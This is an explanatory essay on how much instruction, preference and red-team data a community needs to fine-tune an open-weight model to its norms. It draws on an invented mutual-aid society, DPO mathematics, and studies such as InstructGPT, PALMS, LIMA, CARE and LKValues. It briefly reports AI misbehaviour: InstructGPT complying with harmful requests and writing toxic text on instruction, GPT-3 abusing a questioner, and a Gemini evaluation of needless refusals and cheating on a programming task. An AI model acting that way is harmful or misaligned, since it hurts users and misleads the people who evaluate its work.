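# How Much Preference, Instruction and Red-Team Data a Community Needs to Set a Language Model's Values

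## What data shapes a model's values, and when is it the limiting input?

A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on examples. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A community here means any group of people, from an association to a country, that wants a model to follow its norms. In principle, a community can fine-tune an open-weight model to answer as its members would wish.

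A model's "values" here are the positions its answers take when a question calls for judgement as well as facts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the value-laden question of whether a country should stop immigration from the factual question of what the current rate is.

In an invented example, a religious mutual-aid society has 20,000 members, who pay into a common fund that lends to them without interest. After a death, other members bring meals and sit with the family, and nobody expects the mourners to work or settle accounts for the first week. Members take family quarrels to a mediator both sides accept before going to court, unless someone is in danger. The society wants an assistant that answers questions about grief, debt and family according to these norms.

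### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, the base model GPT-3 returned three more story requests, presumably because writing exercises tend to come in lists. InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3, wrote the story.

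The first step from one to the other uses instruction data, which consists of prompts paired with example answers that the model learns to imitate. Training adjusts the weights to make each example answer more probable given its prompt. One record for the society might have the prompt "My father died on Tuesday and my manager wants me back tomorrow. What should I do?" The member who writes the answer offers condolences, explains that the society expects no one to work in the first week of mourning, suggests wording for a note to the manager, and gives the number of the volunteers who bring meals. She doesn't discuss why the death happened, because by custom mourners raise that themselves.

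Preference data records which of two or more answers a person prefers. These candidate responses usually come from a model. Suppose a member has borrowed from a payday lender and cannot make the next payment. Response A explains how to move the debt to a bank loan at a lower rate. Response B points her to the society's interest-free fund and tells her there is no shame in asking. A member who reads both picks B. A financial adviser elsewhere might well pick A, and neither would be wrong. The record contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for it. Developers collect such choices partly because, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

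Red-team data consists of prompts that people write to draw out harmful answers, with labels or better answers attached. For the society, one such prompt comes from a woman whose husband hits her. The elders have told her that a good wife keeps the peace, and she asks how to word an apology to him. A model that applies the society's rule about mediators too broadly might send her to one. The better answer puts her safety first and cites the exception in the rule. Red-team data doesn't need its own training stage, because a prompt with a better answer attached can be used as instruction data, and a prompt with two candidate responses can be used as preference data.

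InstructGPT shows why a developer cannot leave out red-team data. During training, the labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness, and the model mostly did what users requested, even when the request was harmful. When instructed to be toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues suggested having labellers search for the model's worst behaviour and adding the labelled results to the training data.

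### What one preference pair does

To learn from choices, a training method needs some account of how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$, the reward, and sets

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, people choose A half of the time. A lead of one point gives A 73% of the choices, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The formula also works backwards: if nine members in ten pick the interest-free fund over the bank loan, the fund answer leads by about 2.2 points.

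The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a comparison cannot reveal that both answers are poor. If neither response mentions the society's fund, comparing them will never teach the model that the fund exists. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all members. If half of the members want strict answers about debt and the other half want lenient ones, both kinds of answer get equal scores, which hides the disagreement.

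InstructGPT's developers trained a separate reward model to predict these scores and then used reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called PPO, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood after instruction training. A number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. For any reward, one can write down the best possible model $\pi$ under this goal, and then solve that expression for the reward:

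$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, and $Z(x)$ a term that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share it, and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains involves only the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference. Each answer has an implied score,

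$$s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

and the loss that training tries to reduce is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

Training on a preference pair makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable, both measured against the reference model. The size of the change depends on the pair's weight, which starts at one half because the model and the reference are initially identical. The weight falls towards zero as the model comes to favour the chosen answer, and rises towards one if it comes to favour the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting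 could cause a model's output to degenerate.

Training on the pair largely leaves alone the traits that the two answers share. Both responses about the payday loan are polite and take the woman's trouble seriously, so pushing one up and the other down leaves those traits about where they were. The model learns from the contrast between a cheaper loan and the fund, but also from any accidental difference. If the fund answer happens to be shorter, for example, training also shifts the model slightly toward shorter answers.

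### Which data moves the values

Bhatia and colleagues measured the practical consequences of this cancellation. They trained four base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first on instruction data and then on preference data. At intervals they asked the models 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

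Instruction data caused most of the change in values, and did so early in training. The 3-billion-parameter Llama became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and its neutrality was already near its peak after 9% of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of general tasks, became one point more neutral and 15 points more supportive. Both shifts resemble the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach instruction-following and did not set out to teach a particular view on immigration.

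Training on two widely used preference datasets then changed the models' values much less. The researchers describe the drift as "minimal to no", which is a slight understatement, since one of their three algorithms raised support for climate action by 27 points on one dataset. But most of the shifts they report for that dataset were under 15 points, probably because the chosen and rejected answers differed far more in length, tone and style than in stance. To check this, the researchers had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as chosen, DPO raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 53 points. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards the opposing stance, because the model gave that stance a low probability to begin with. PPO, under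 its usual penalty for drift, hardly moved the model in either direction. So preference data can change a model's values if the answers in each pair disagree about values, though the algorithm and the model's starting point also matter.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a similar obstacle, based on a survey of 15,000 people in five countries and the answers of 21 models. The candidate responses in standard preference datasets are so alike that four common methods of fitting a model to preferences could not learn widespread human preferences from them. Three of these methods train the model, and the fourth only prompts it.

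Large commercial models show some sign of the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* comp, for two Gemini models, base versions given only instruction training (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) with the released versions, which had also gone through the later stages. The two sets of models scored similarly on needless refusals, unsafe answers and cheating in a programming task. The researchers do not extend the finding to other model families.

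This evidence suggests that the society would do better to start with example answers than with comparisons. Comparisons are worth members' time mainly when the candidate responses differ on a norm.

### The data behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the usual historical reference point for how much human data it takes to train an assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, and used their work to build three training sets.

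| Training set | Prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 12,725 | A written answer to each |
| Preference data | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 candidate responses |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

The preference count understates the number of comparisons. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the data came to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties. The instruction count overstates how many instructions the contractors wrote, because the researchers often built several examples from one contractor's instruction by varying the sample questions and answers that went with it.

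Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

Very little of this data concerned values. Among the prompts annotated for this, only 0.3% in the instruction data and 1.1% in the preference data were requests for a moral judgement. If the 0.3% held across all 12,725 instruction examples, about 40 of them would be such requests. Requests for opinions were more common, at around 8% in both sets. Most of the human effort went into making a text predictor useful, and a group that downloads a finished assistant does not have to repeat that work.

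Ouyang and colleagues were frank about whose preferences they had taught their model. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts for comparison. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they had not been trained on nearly as well as the choices of those whose labels they had (69.6% against 72.4%), but all of these people had come through the same hiring process. The researchers thought one way forward was a model that different groups could easily fine-tune to represent them.

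The datasets used to train general assistants have grown a lot since InstructGPT. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses the public datasets behind Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They contain 2,152,112 instruction examples, about 170 times as many as InstructGPT's, and 259,922 preference pairs. But both models' datasets were meant for building a general assistant, and a group that wants to change how an existing one talks about debt has a much narrower task.

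### What a binding limit is

Asking whether data is what limits such a group is similar to asking what limits a country's economic growth. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) examines why reforms that worked very well in one country did little in another. It advises governments to look for the most binding constraint, the one whose relaxation brings the largest direct gain. This may not be the largest visible obstacle. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from dropping the tax if its growth is limited by low demand for investment rather than a shortage of savings.

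A community's limiting input is the one that holds back the result, so that more of the other inputs would not help. An input can be expensive or obviously scarce without being the limiting one. The limiting input can also change, since a group that obtains what it was missing will eventually be limited by something else.

A group needs roughly five inputs:

- Weights that it can download and train.
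- Computing power. This can be modest: Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory, using a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.
- Data of the kinds that the society's examples illustrate.
- A base model that knows the group's world, including its language, its texts and the situations its members write about. The partial shifts in *Value Drifts* suggest that preference pairs work best on answers the model already finds fairly probable.
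- A way to test the result.

The last of these is easy to underrate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist that anyone claiming success must state whose preferences define it. In their invented example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question: 80% of one group say yes, and 20% of the other do. A model that swaps the two groups is badly wrong about both, yet its overall average of 50% is exactly right. The society's assistant could similarly match the membership as a whole while attributing older members' views to the young. To catch this error, the society would need enough respondents in each subgroup, and finer divisions leave fewer people in each. Testing therefore requires human judgements too, and a group that has too few for training may also have too few for testing.

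### The claim and its opponents

The claim under examination is that once weights are open and fine-tuning is cheap, human-made data is what most groups lack.

Much of the evidence that preference data is the limiting input comes from how human feedback is bought and sold. According to *The future of open human feedback* (2025), the leading AI companies collect most of this feedback and do not release it. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Vendors serve large customers first, and even a small contract can cost a newcomer about half a million dollars. Reusing another project's data has drawbacks too, because preference data works best when the candidate responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, and the data would reflect someone else's norms. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via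 Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists culturally specific settings among those where data is too scarce. It also says its results strengthen the hypothesis that models aligned to one set of preferences are unfit to judge by another. If that hypothesis is right, the society cannot expect an off-the-shelf model to answer the payday-loan comparison as its members would.

The argument against collecting much human data is that a group can manage with very little, or can have a model produce the rest. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference data, and the synthetic data did as well or better at every budget where they tried both, with high scores for a few hundred dollars. Some human data even made models worse, as happened with training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes. Lambert reports that many new teams already use AI feedback instead of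 collecting their own data. A society could also write down its principles once, as a constitution, and let a model apply them. But the equal-budget experiment covered only helpfulness and summarization, adding more synthetic data soon stopped helping, and a model judged which answers won. The labelling model had already learned what counts as helpful from its own training. It may not have learned the society's rules on lending and mourning, so the case against human data depends on whether a model can apply such rules correctly from a written description.

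## How many examples does it take to teach a model a group's norms?

In 2021 two OpenAI researchers changed how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive subjects by fine-tuning it on 80 example answers. Other projects have used from a few hundred labelled comparisons to 120,000 written examples, and the largest of these sets made one model worse. How many examples a group needs depends heavily on what its chosen model has already learned. The published counts are also hard to compare because researchers have counted and measured different things.

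### Eighty answers from a hired writer

GPT-3, a base model, sometimes answered personal questions with abuse. When asked why consent to sex is necessary, it called the person asking a rapist. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tried to change such behaviour with very little data. They chose eight topics, including health, relationships, political opinion and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. On health, for example, the model should not diagnose or prescribe. On relationships, it should oppose violations of trust and otherwise leave standards to the people involved. The researchers drew on US law and international human rights law, and presented their positions as one possible set.

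The researchers then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy covered history, science, technology and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. Only ten dealt with the topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, and for these the researchers gave the writer an outline of the answer they wanted. In one, a person whose spouse has hit them asks how to cover the scar. The writer's answer suggests turning to a trusted person, a domestic violence hotline or the police, and doesn't explain how to cover the scar. The mutual-aid society could write a very similar answer for the woman whose elders want her to apologise to her husband.

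The quality of the writing mattered. In a first attempt, one of the researchers, who was not a professional writer, wrote the examples, and the model's answers were no better than hers. The model's answers also tended to be more biased, though the researchers did not look into why.

The researchers wrote 40 new questions, five per topic, and had each model answer every question three times. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher on all eight topics. The average rose from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 on politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3 models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found the largest improvement in the largest models. Fine-tuning hardly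 reduced ordinary abilities such as arithmetic and reading. On most tests, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier accuracy.

Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the training examples, so the model had generalized beyond the 80 answers it was trained on. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that it was drawing on pretraining text that expressed similar views. They also suggested that larger models should need fewer examples for the same change, but they did not test this.

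The model learned some things the researchers did not intend. When the largest model completed sentences about religious groups, its top term for Muslims was a reference to Islamism before fine-tuning and "heterosexual" afterward. Smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism. Even the improved answers carried assumptions. The untuned model's answer to a question about when to propose marriage was mostly about saving for a ring, while the tuned model's was about whether both partners felt ready. The researchers preferred the second answer but noted that it could impose a Western idea of marriage on people who don't share it.

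### Where the number 80 came from

In small preliminary experiments described in an appendix to PALMS, Solaiman and Dennison trained the 175-billion-parameter model on growing numbers of their own examples. They tracked its punctuation, whether it answered the question, and whether its answers were the right length. These measures mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. The researchers started with 70 to be safe, and they improved the dataset once after a first evaluation. People sometimes read PALMS as evidence that about 60 examples are enough to set a model's values, but the measures behind that figure did not test values.

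None of those measures concerns values. A model might learn within 60 examples to answer a question in two paragraphs and still take the wrong side in them. The experiment gives a rough minimum number of examples for teaching one model the form of an answer, but nobody on the project varied the number of examples to see when the ratings on the eight topics stopped rising.

The comparison with a control group also has a weakness. To check whether good writing alone would help, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages of ordinary prose, about as long as the example answers. This reduced toxic language a little, but much less than the 80 answers did. However, the control passages were not answers to questions, so only the PALMS models were trained on calm advice. Part of the gap in ratings therefore probably reflects an assistant's manner more than the eight positions. Almost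 any set of polite answers would have made the reply about consent less abusive. A second set of 80 answers, equally well written but taking the opposite positions, would separate the two effects. The researchers suggest trying such a control.

They also wondered whether putting the examples in the prompt would work as well as training on them. The full set was too long to fit in GPT-3's prompt. It is at most about 27,000 words, which fits in the prompt of many current models, so a group can now try its examples that way before paying for training.

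### Bringing out what pretraining taught

The best-known case for small datasets is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any preference data. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The researchers explained the result with their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

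LIMA's dataset, like InstructGPT's 12,725 instruction examples, was for training a general assistant. Only 13 of its 1,000 examples were about safety. The model still gave safe answers to about 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though it did worse on malicious ones.

The hypothesis plausibly explains why a few examples can have a large effect. Pretraining text contains answers to questions about debt from bankers, priests, worried parents and people selling loans, and a base model can continue a question in any of these voices. Fine-tuning on the society's answers only has to make an existing voice, one that treats lending as mutual help, more probable than the banker's. Each example is evidence about which voice to use, and the change carries over to questions that none of the examples mention.

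Examples should therefore be much less effective at teaching what the model didn't learn in pretraining. The pretraining data probably covers mourning customs and interest-free loans in various religions at length, but it certainly doesn't include the phone number of the volunteers who bring meals or the rule that nobody settles accounts for a week. The society has to state facts like these outright in the training examples or include them in the prompt each time.

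The main objection to the hypothesis is that LIMA's judges rated the overall quality of answers, which depends heavily on style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with right and wrong answers. In mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning, scores kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples. The gains roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the data brought a predictable but shrinking improvement. A handful of examples changed the style of the answers but did not maximize the scores.

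Norms involve both style and skill. Offering condolences before practical advice is close to a style, and a model might learn it from a few dozen examples. Knowing when danger overrides the rule about mediators is more like a skill, since the model has to recognise danger in descriptions that don't name it. If the objection applies to norms too, the society would need far more examples of the exception than of the condolences. No one has measured this directly for a community's norms.

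### Native speakers' judgements in three languages

PALMS and LIMA both used English, the most common language in the pretraining data of GPT-3 and Llama. Solaiman and Dennison warned that their method, PALMS, might have difficulty with cultures that are thinly represented in pretraining data. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, along with 31,700 answers that native speakers had rated. Its training set had 1,513 questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese.

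These small numbers of questions still required many judgements. Each question has about nine rated answers, which can yield up to 36 preference pairs. If the project's nine main annotators had done all the rating, each would have scored about 3,500 answers, which is roughly three weeks of full-time work at two minutes an answer.

Training on these preferences improved several models' scores for cultural awareness. The largest gain in the main results was 29%, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in Chinese. Guo and colleagues also mention a 74% improvement but don't name the model. The graph behind that figure covers Chinese data and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2. These percentages depend on a model's starting score. On a ten-point scale, a rise of 1.5 points is a 75% improvement for a model that started at 2, but a 25% improvement for one that started at 6.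 The 29% is the better figure to quote because we know which model it describes.

The native speakers' preferences also helped more than generic preference data, even though the generic datasets in Arabic and Japanese were 3 to 17 times larger. The generic Chinese dataset did not have that size advantage. Even a quarter of the native data, which would be about 160 to 380 questions depending on the language, brought some improvement. A group with few volunteers may therefore gain more from a few hundred questions about its own customs than from thousands of generic ones.

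But the models that started out weak hardly improved, while those that already handled a culture fairly well gained most from the training. Guo and colleagues found that this led to a gap between models from different regions, whose developers had unequal access to culturally relevant text. We would expect this from the superficial alignment hypothesis, because preference data can make a good answer more probable only if the model can produce one.

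Guo and colleagues then compared ordinary models with versions further pretrained on Japanese text. The Japanese versions generally scored one to three points higher out of ten, while preference training on the CARE data added around 0.2 to 0.4. The pattern didn't hold for every model, and one of Gemma's gains was only 0.10 points. The comparison also overstates the effect of pretraining, because the Japanese versions had received instruction training as well, and the scores don't separate the two effects. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a group should test several models on its own questions before it collects any labels, since choosing a better starting model may improve scores more than the whole labelling effort.

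A model can have "cultural awareness" without holding a group's values. It can know how a Japanese funeral proceeds and still give a grieving person advice that most Japanese people would find cold. Nine main annotators are also few for three cultures, each with serious internal disagreements. Larger collections such as Community Alignment address that problem by drawing on many more people.

### Forty survey values and 120,000 examples

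*LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026), a Sri Lankan project, took the opposite approach, using a short survey and a very large amount of generated text. The survey asked people in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 candidate values. Most came from international questionnaires such as the World Values Survey, and a language model helped suggest others that those questionnaires miss. The survey received 205 valid responses, and the researchers kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed, including hospitality, modesty and patriotism.

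To turn the values into training data, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini search about 73,000 Sri Lankan news reports from 2009 to 2023 for those that illustrated one of the 40 values. It picked nearly 47,000 and rewrote them as short general situations, each with an explanation of how the situation supports the value. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the resulting English examples, about 150,000 in all, into Sinhala. They trained the models on 120,000 of these, 1,500 times as many as PALMS used, and mixed in 50,000 general Sinhala instructions so that the models would keep their other abilities.

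Three Sri Lankan annotators checked only 100 of the labelled news reports and 100 of the situations, and agreed well with one another about which value each one illustrated. So people contributed a survey, some keyword lists and a few hundred checks to the training data.

The test had 1,000 items. Each presented two statements, and the model had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither could be justified. Some models often didn't answer in any of the four permitted forms, which makes the results harder to interpret. The last column below corrects for this by dividing accuracy by the share of usable answers. This assumes the benchmark counted unusable answers as wrong.

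| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Unusable answers, before and after | Accuracy among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters trained | 61.0% → 86.3% | 18.2% → 0% | 74.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, small set of added parameters | 61.0% → 79.0% | 18.2% → 0.7% | 74.6% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, small set of added parameters | 64.5% → 73.6% | 13.8% → 1.2% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, small set of added parameters | 73.4% → 56.9% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 73.5% → 57.0% |

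By this measure, the larger Qwen model learned to answer in the required form but did not get better at judging the statements. The smaller one did get better, especially when the researchers trained all of its parameters. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, got much worse, and its accuracy in Sinhala fell from 65.5% to 40.8%.

Muthugala and colleagues do not conclude that the data was bad for Aya. After training, Aya wrote the best English explanations of the values, which was the task it had been trained on, but the test required it to choose between fixed options. They think a longer or differently tuned training run might have helped. They may be right, but 120,000 examples of one task still did not guarantee good judgement on a related one. PALMS, by contrast, both trained and tested its models on questions and answers. The content of the examples may also have contributed.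 In every explanation, the situation supports the value, so the training data included no cases where two values conflict or a value doesn't apply, yet the test includes items where neither statement is justified.

Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, scored 95.3% with no Sri Lankan training. A large recent model may already know Sri Lankan norms well enough, in which case the group needs a bigger model more than it needs data. Or the test may mostly measure values that people hold nearly everywhere. The second explanation has some support. When the researchers asked the models to judge the same items by universal standards instead of Sri Lankan ones, the results changed less than they did when the language changed. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the 40 values overlap with widely shared ones. A better test of a community's norms would concentrate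 on questions that its members and outsiders answer differently, such as the one about the payday loan.

The published results don't show how much the value examples contributed on their own. The researchers tested models trained on the mixture but not models trained on the 50,000 general Sinhala instructions alone, and those instructions could account for a good part of the improvement in Sinhala. The training data also contains no Tamil, although the survey included it.

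### Spreading 500 comparisons over 50,000 pairs

A group could also collect a few hundred real judgements and use them to label a much larger set of answers automatically. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* describes a way to do this without using another model to judge the answers.

When a language model reads an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers had a model read pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. They found that the activations for chosen and rejected answers overlapped a great deal, but their averages were clearly different. This was true even in base models, which had not yet been trained on preferences.

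The method takes up to 500 labelled pairs and records the activations $h$ from the middle layers at the last token (roughly, the last word) of each answer. It then fits a very simple classifier, known as a linear probe,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is a chosen one, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For a new pair of answers, A and B, the probe labels the one with the higher $p$ as preferred. Since $\sigma$ always increases and $b$ is the same for both, A wins exactly when $w \cdot (h_A - h_B) > 0$. In other words, the 500 labels serve to find one direction among the model's activations, and the probe prefers whichever answer lies further along it. Labelling 50,000 new pairs in this way takes no human work, and the group can then train on them with DPO or a similar method.

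The probes' labels are often wrong. On HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, the probes picked the answer humans preferred in 57% to 62% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, but human annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of that dataset. On Nectar, another public preference dataset, the probes were right in 75% to 80% of pairs. Labels that are 60% correct can still be useful, because 50,000 of them contain 10,000 more correct labels than wrong ones, and random errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors are more harmful. The errors on Nectar correlated with differences in the answers' length, and a model trained on such labels would learn those errors along with the preference.

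The fairest test used the same 500 human labels from HH-RLHF for both approaches. The first trained a model directly on those labels with DPO, and the second trained it on 50,000 pairs that the probe had labelled. A model judge preferred the results of the second approach for four of the five models. The margin was 47% to 29% for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, with the rest ties, but only 38.0% to 37.6% for Gemma 3. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly better with direct training.

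The researchers then gave the direct approach more human labels to see when it would catch up, and it did so somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500. Under DPO, 500 human labels with a probe therefore worked about as well as two to five times as many without one. This is probably the study's most useful finding for a group planning its work. A group that can get several thousand human labels has little reason to use the probe.

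The researchers also report stronger results with IPO, a variant of DPO that is less sensitive to wrong labels. In some settings, models trained with IPO on the probe's labels beat models trained on 50,000 human labels. But on Nectar and on UltraFeedback, a third dataset, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in all ten settings. The wins over human data are therefore unlikely to come from information about people's preferences in the probe's labels. A small human evaluation on HH-RLHF did favour the probe's labels over random ones under IPO, so the evidence on that dataset is mixed.

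All three of these datasets contain fairly general preferences. The one experiment with a specific population used 500 labels from Africans aged 18 to 24 in PRISM, a collection of choices by people from many countries. The probe then labelled the full dataset of about 27,000 pairs. In six of eight settings, models trained on the probe's labels wrote answers closer to the ones the group had preferred than models trained directly on all of the group's own labels did. Most of the gains were between 3% and 12%. The measure is an automatic comparison of texts, which reflects similarity more than approval, so young Africans might judge the answers differently.

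The researchers plotted PRISM activations for only one model. In its base version, the activations for chosen and rejected answers were separated, but in the released assistant version much or all of that separation was gone. The same training had increased the separation on mainstream datasets. If this happens generally, a group with unusual norms should fit its probe on a base model, or on one that has had only instruction training, rather than on a finished assistant.

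### Comparing the counts

| Study | Training examples | Model size (parameters) | What changed | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | 80 written answers | 125 million to 175 billion | Answers moved closer to written positions on eight topics, most in the largest models | Human ratings from 1 to 5 |
| *LIMA* | 1,000 prompts and answers | 65 billion | Answers equalled or beat GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons | Human choices between answers |
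| Guo and colleagues | 644 to 1,513 questions per language, with about nine rated answers each | 8 billion for the largest gain in the main results | Cultural awareness rose by up to 29%; weak models hardly improved | Scores out of 10 |
| Muthugala and colleagues | 120,000 generated examples and 50,000 general instructions | 4 to 9 billion | Accuracy rose by 9 to 25 points in Qwen models and fell by 16.5 in Aya | 1,000 items with four possible answers |
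| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* | 500 human comparisons, spread over 50,000 pairs | 0.6 to 14 billion | Beat direct training on the same 500 in four of five models | A model judge, with a small human check |

Fitting a trend to these numbers would be a mistake, partly because their units differ. A PALMS answer took a professional writer perhaps an hour, a CARE rating took a native speaker a minute or two, and an LKValues example took no human time beyond the survey and the spot checks. Projects that train on synthetic documents, such as articles about animal welfare, use yet another unit.

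The models also differed in how closely they followed the target norms to begin with. GPT-3's training data contained an enormous amount of English that condemns violence and very little that follows the rules of a particular mutual-aid society. A few dozen examples may be enough to teach a norm that a model already half-follows, but they could have almost no effect if the norm contradicts what most of the pretraining text recommends. In a language the model can barely write, no number of preference pairs is likely to be enough.

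Improvement in punctuation levelled off at 60 examples, but improvement in other things a group cares about will level off later or not at all. Three of the five studies, LIMA, CARE and the work on label propagation, varied the amount of data and had the resulting answers judged. LIMA ran this test on a smaller model, whose ratings for general helpfulness stayed about level as the training set grew from roughly 2,000 examples to 32,000. None of the three studied the norms of a single organised community.

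A group can estimate how many examples it needs with a small experiment. The society might write 200 answers and set aside 100 further questions on which its norms differ from ordinary advice. It could then train on 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the answers and have members mark which of each model's 100 test answers they would accept. With 100 questions, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences would mean little. If acceptance is still clearly rising at 200, writing more answers is worth the effort. If it levels off at 50 with half of the test answers still unacceptable, members should read the failures before writing more, because the model may lack facts about the society or may be too weak in the society's language.

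## How many people and comparisons does it take to learn what a group prefers?

Eighty example answers changed what GPT-3 wrote about violence and politics, but Solaiman and Dennison had already decided what those answers should say. A community first has to find out what its members want, and the amount of data this takes has little to do with how much a model needs for training. If all 20,000 members of the mutual-aid society agreed about debt, the society could learn their view by asking one member, but it would still have to write dozens or hundreds of examples for the model. If the members were evenly divided, the society would have to ask hundreds of them just to measure the split.

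### The arithmetic of asking

Suppose the society picks $n$ members at random and shows each of them the two responses about the payday loan. If a share $p$ of all members prefers the interest-free fund, the share in the sample will differ a little from $p$ by chance. In about 95% of samples the difference is no larger than a margin $m$, where

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

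An even split requires the most people. With $p = 0.5$ and a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is 384.2, so the society has to ask 385 people. Doubling the margin to ten points cuts the number to a quarter, so 97 people are enough. If 90% of the members agree, the five-point margin requires 139 people.

The size of the group hardly matters unless the group is small. For a society of 20,000 people, the usual correction for a finite population lowers the required sample from 385 people to 377. For an association of 500, it lowers the sample to 218, which is still more than two-fifths of the members.

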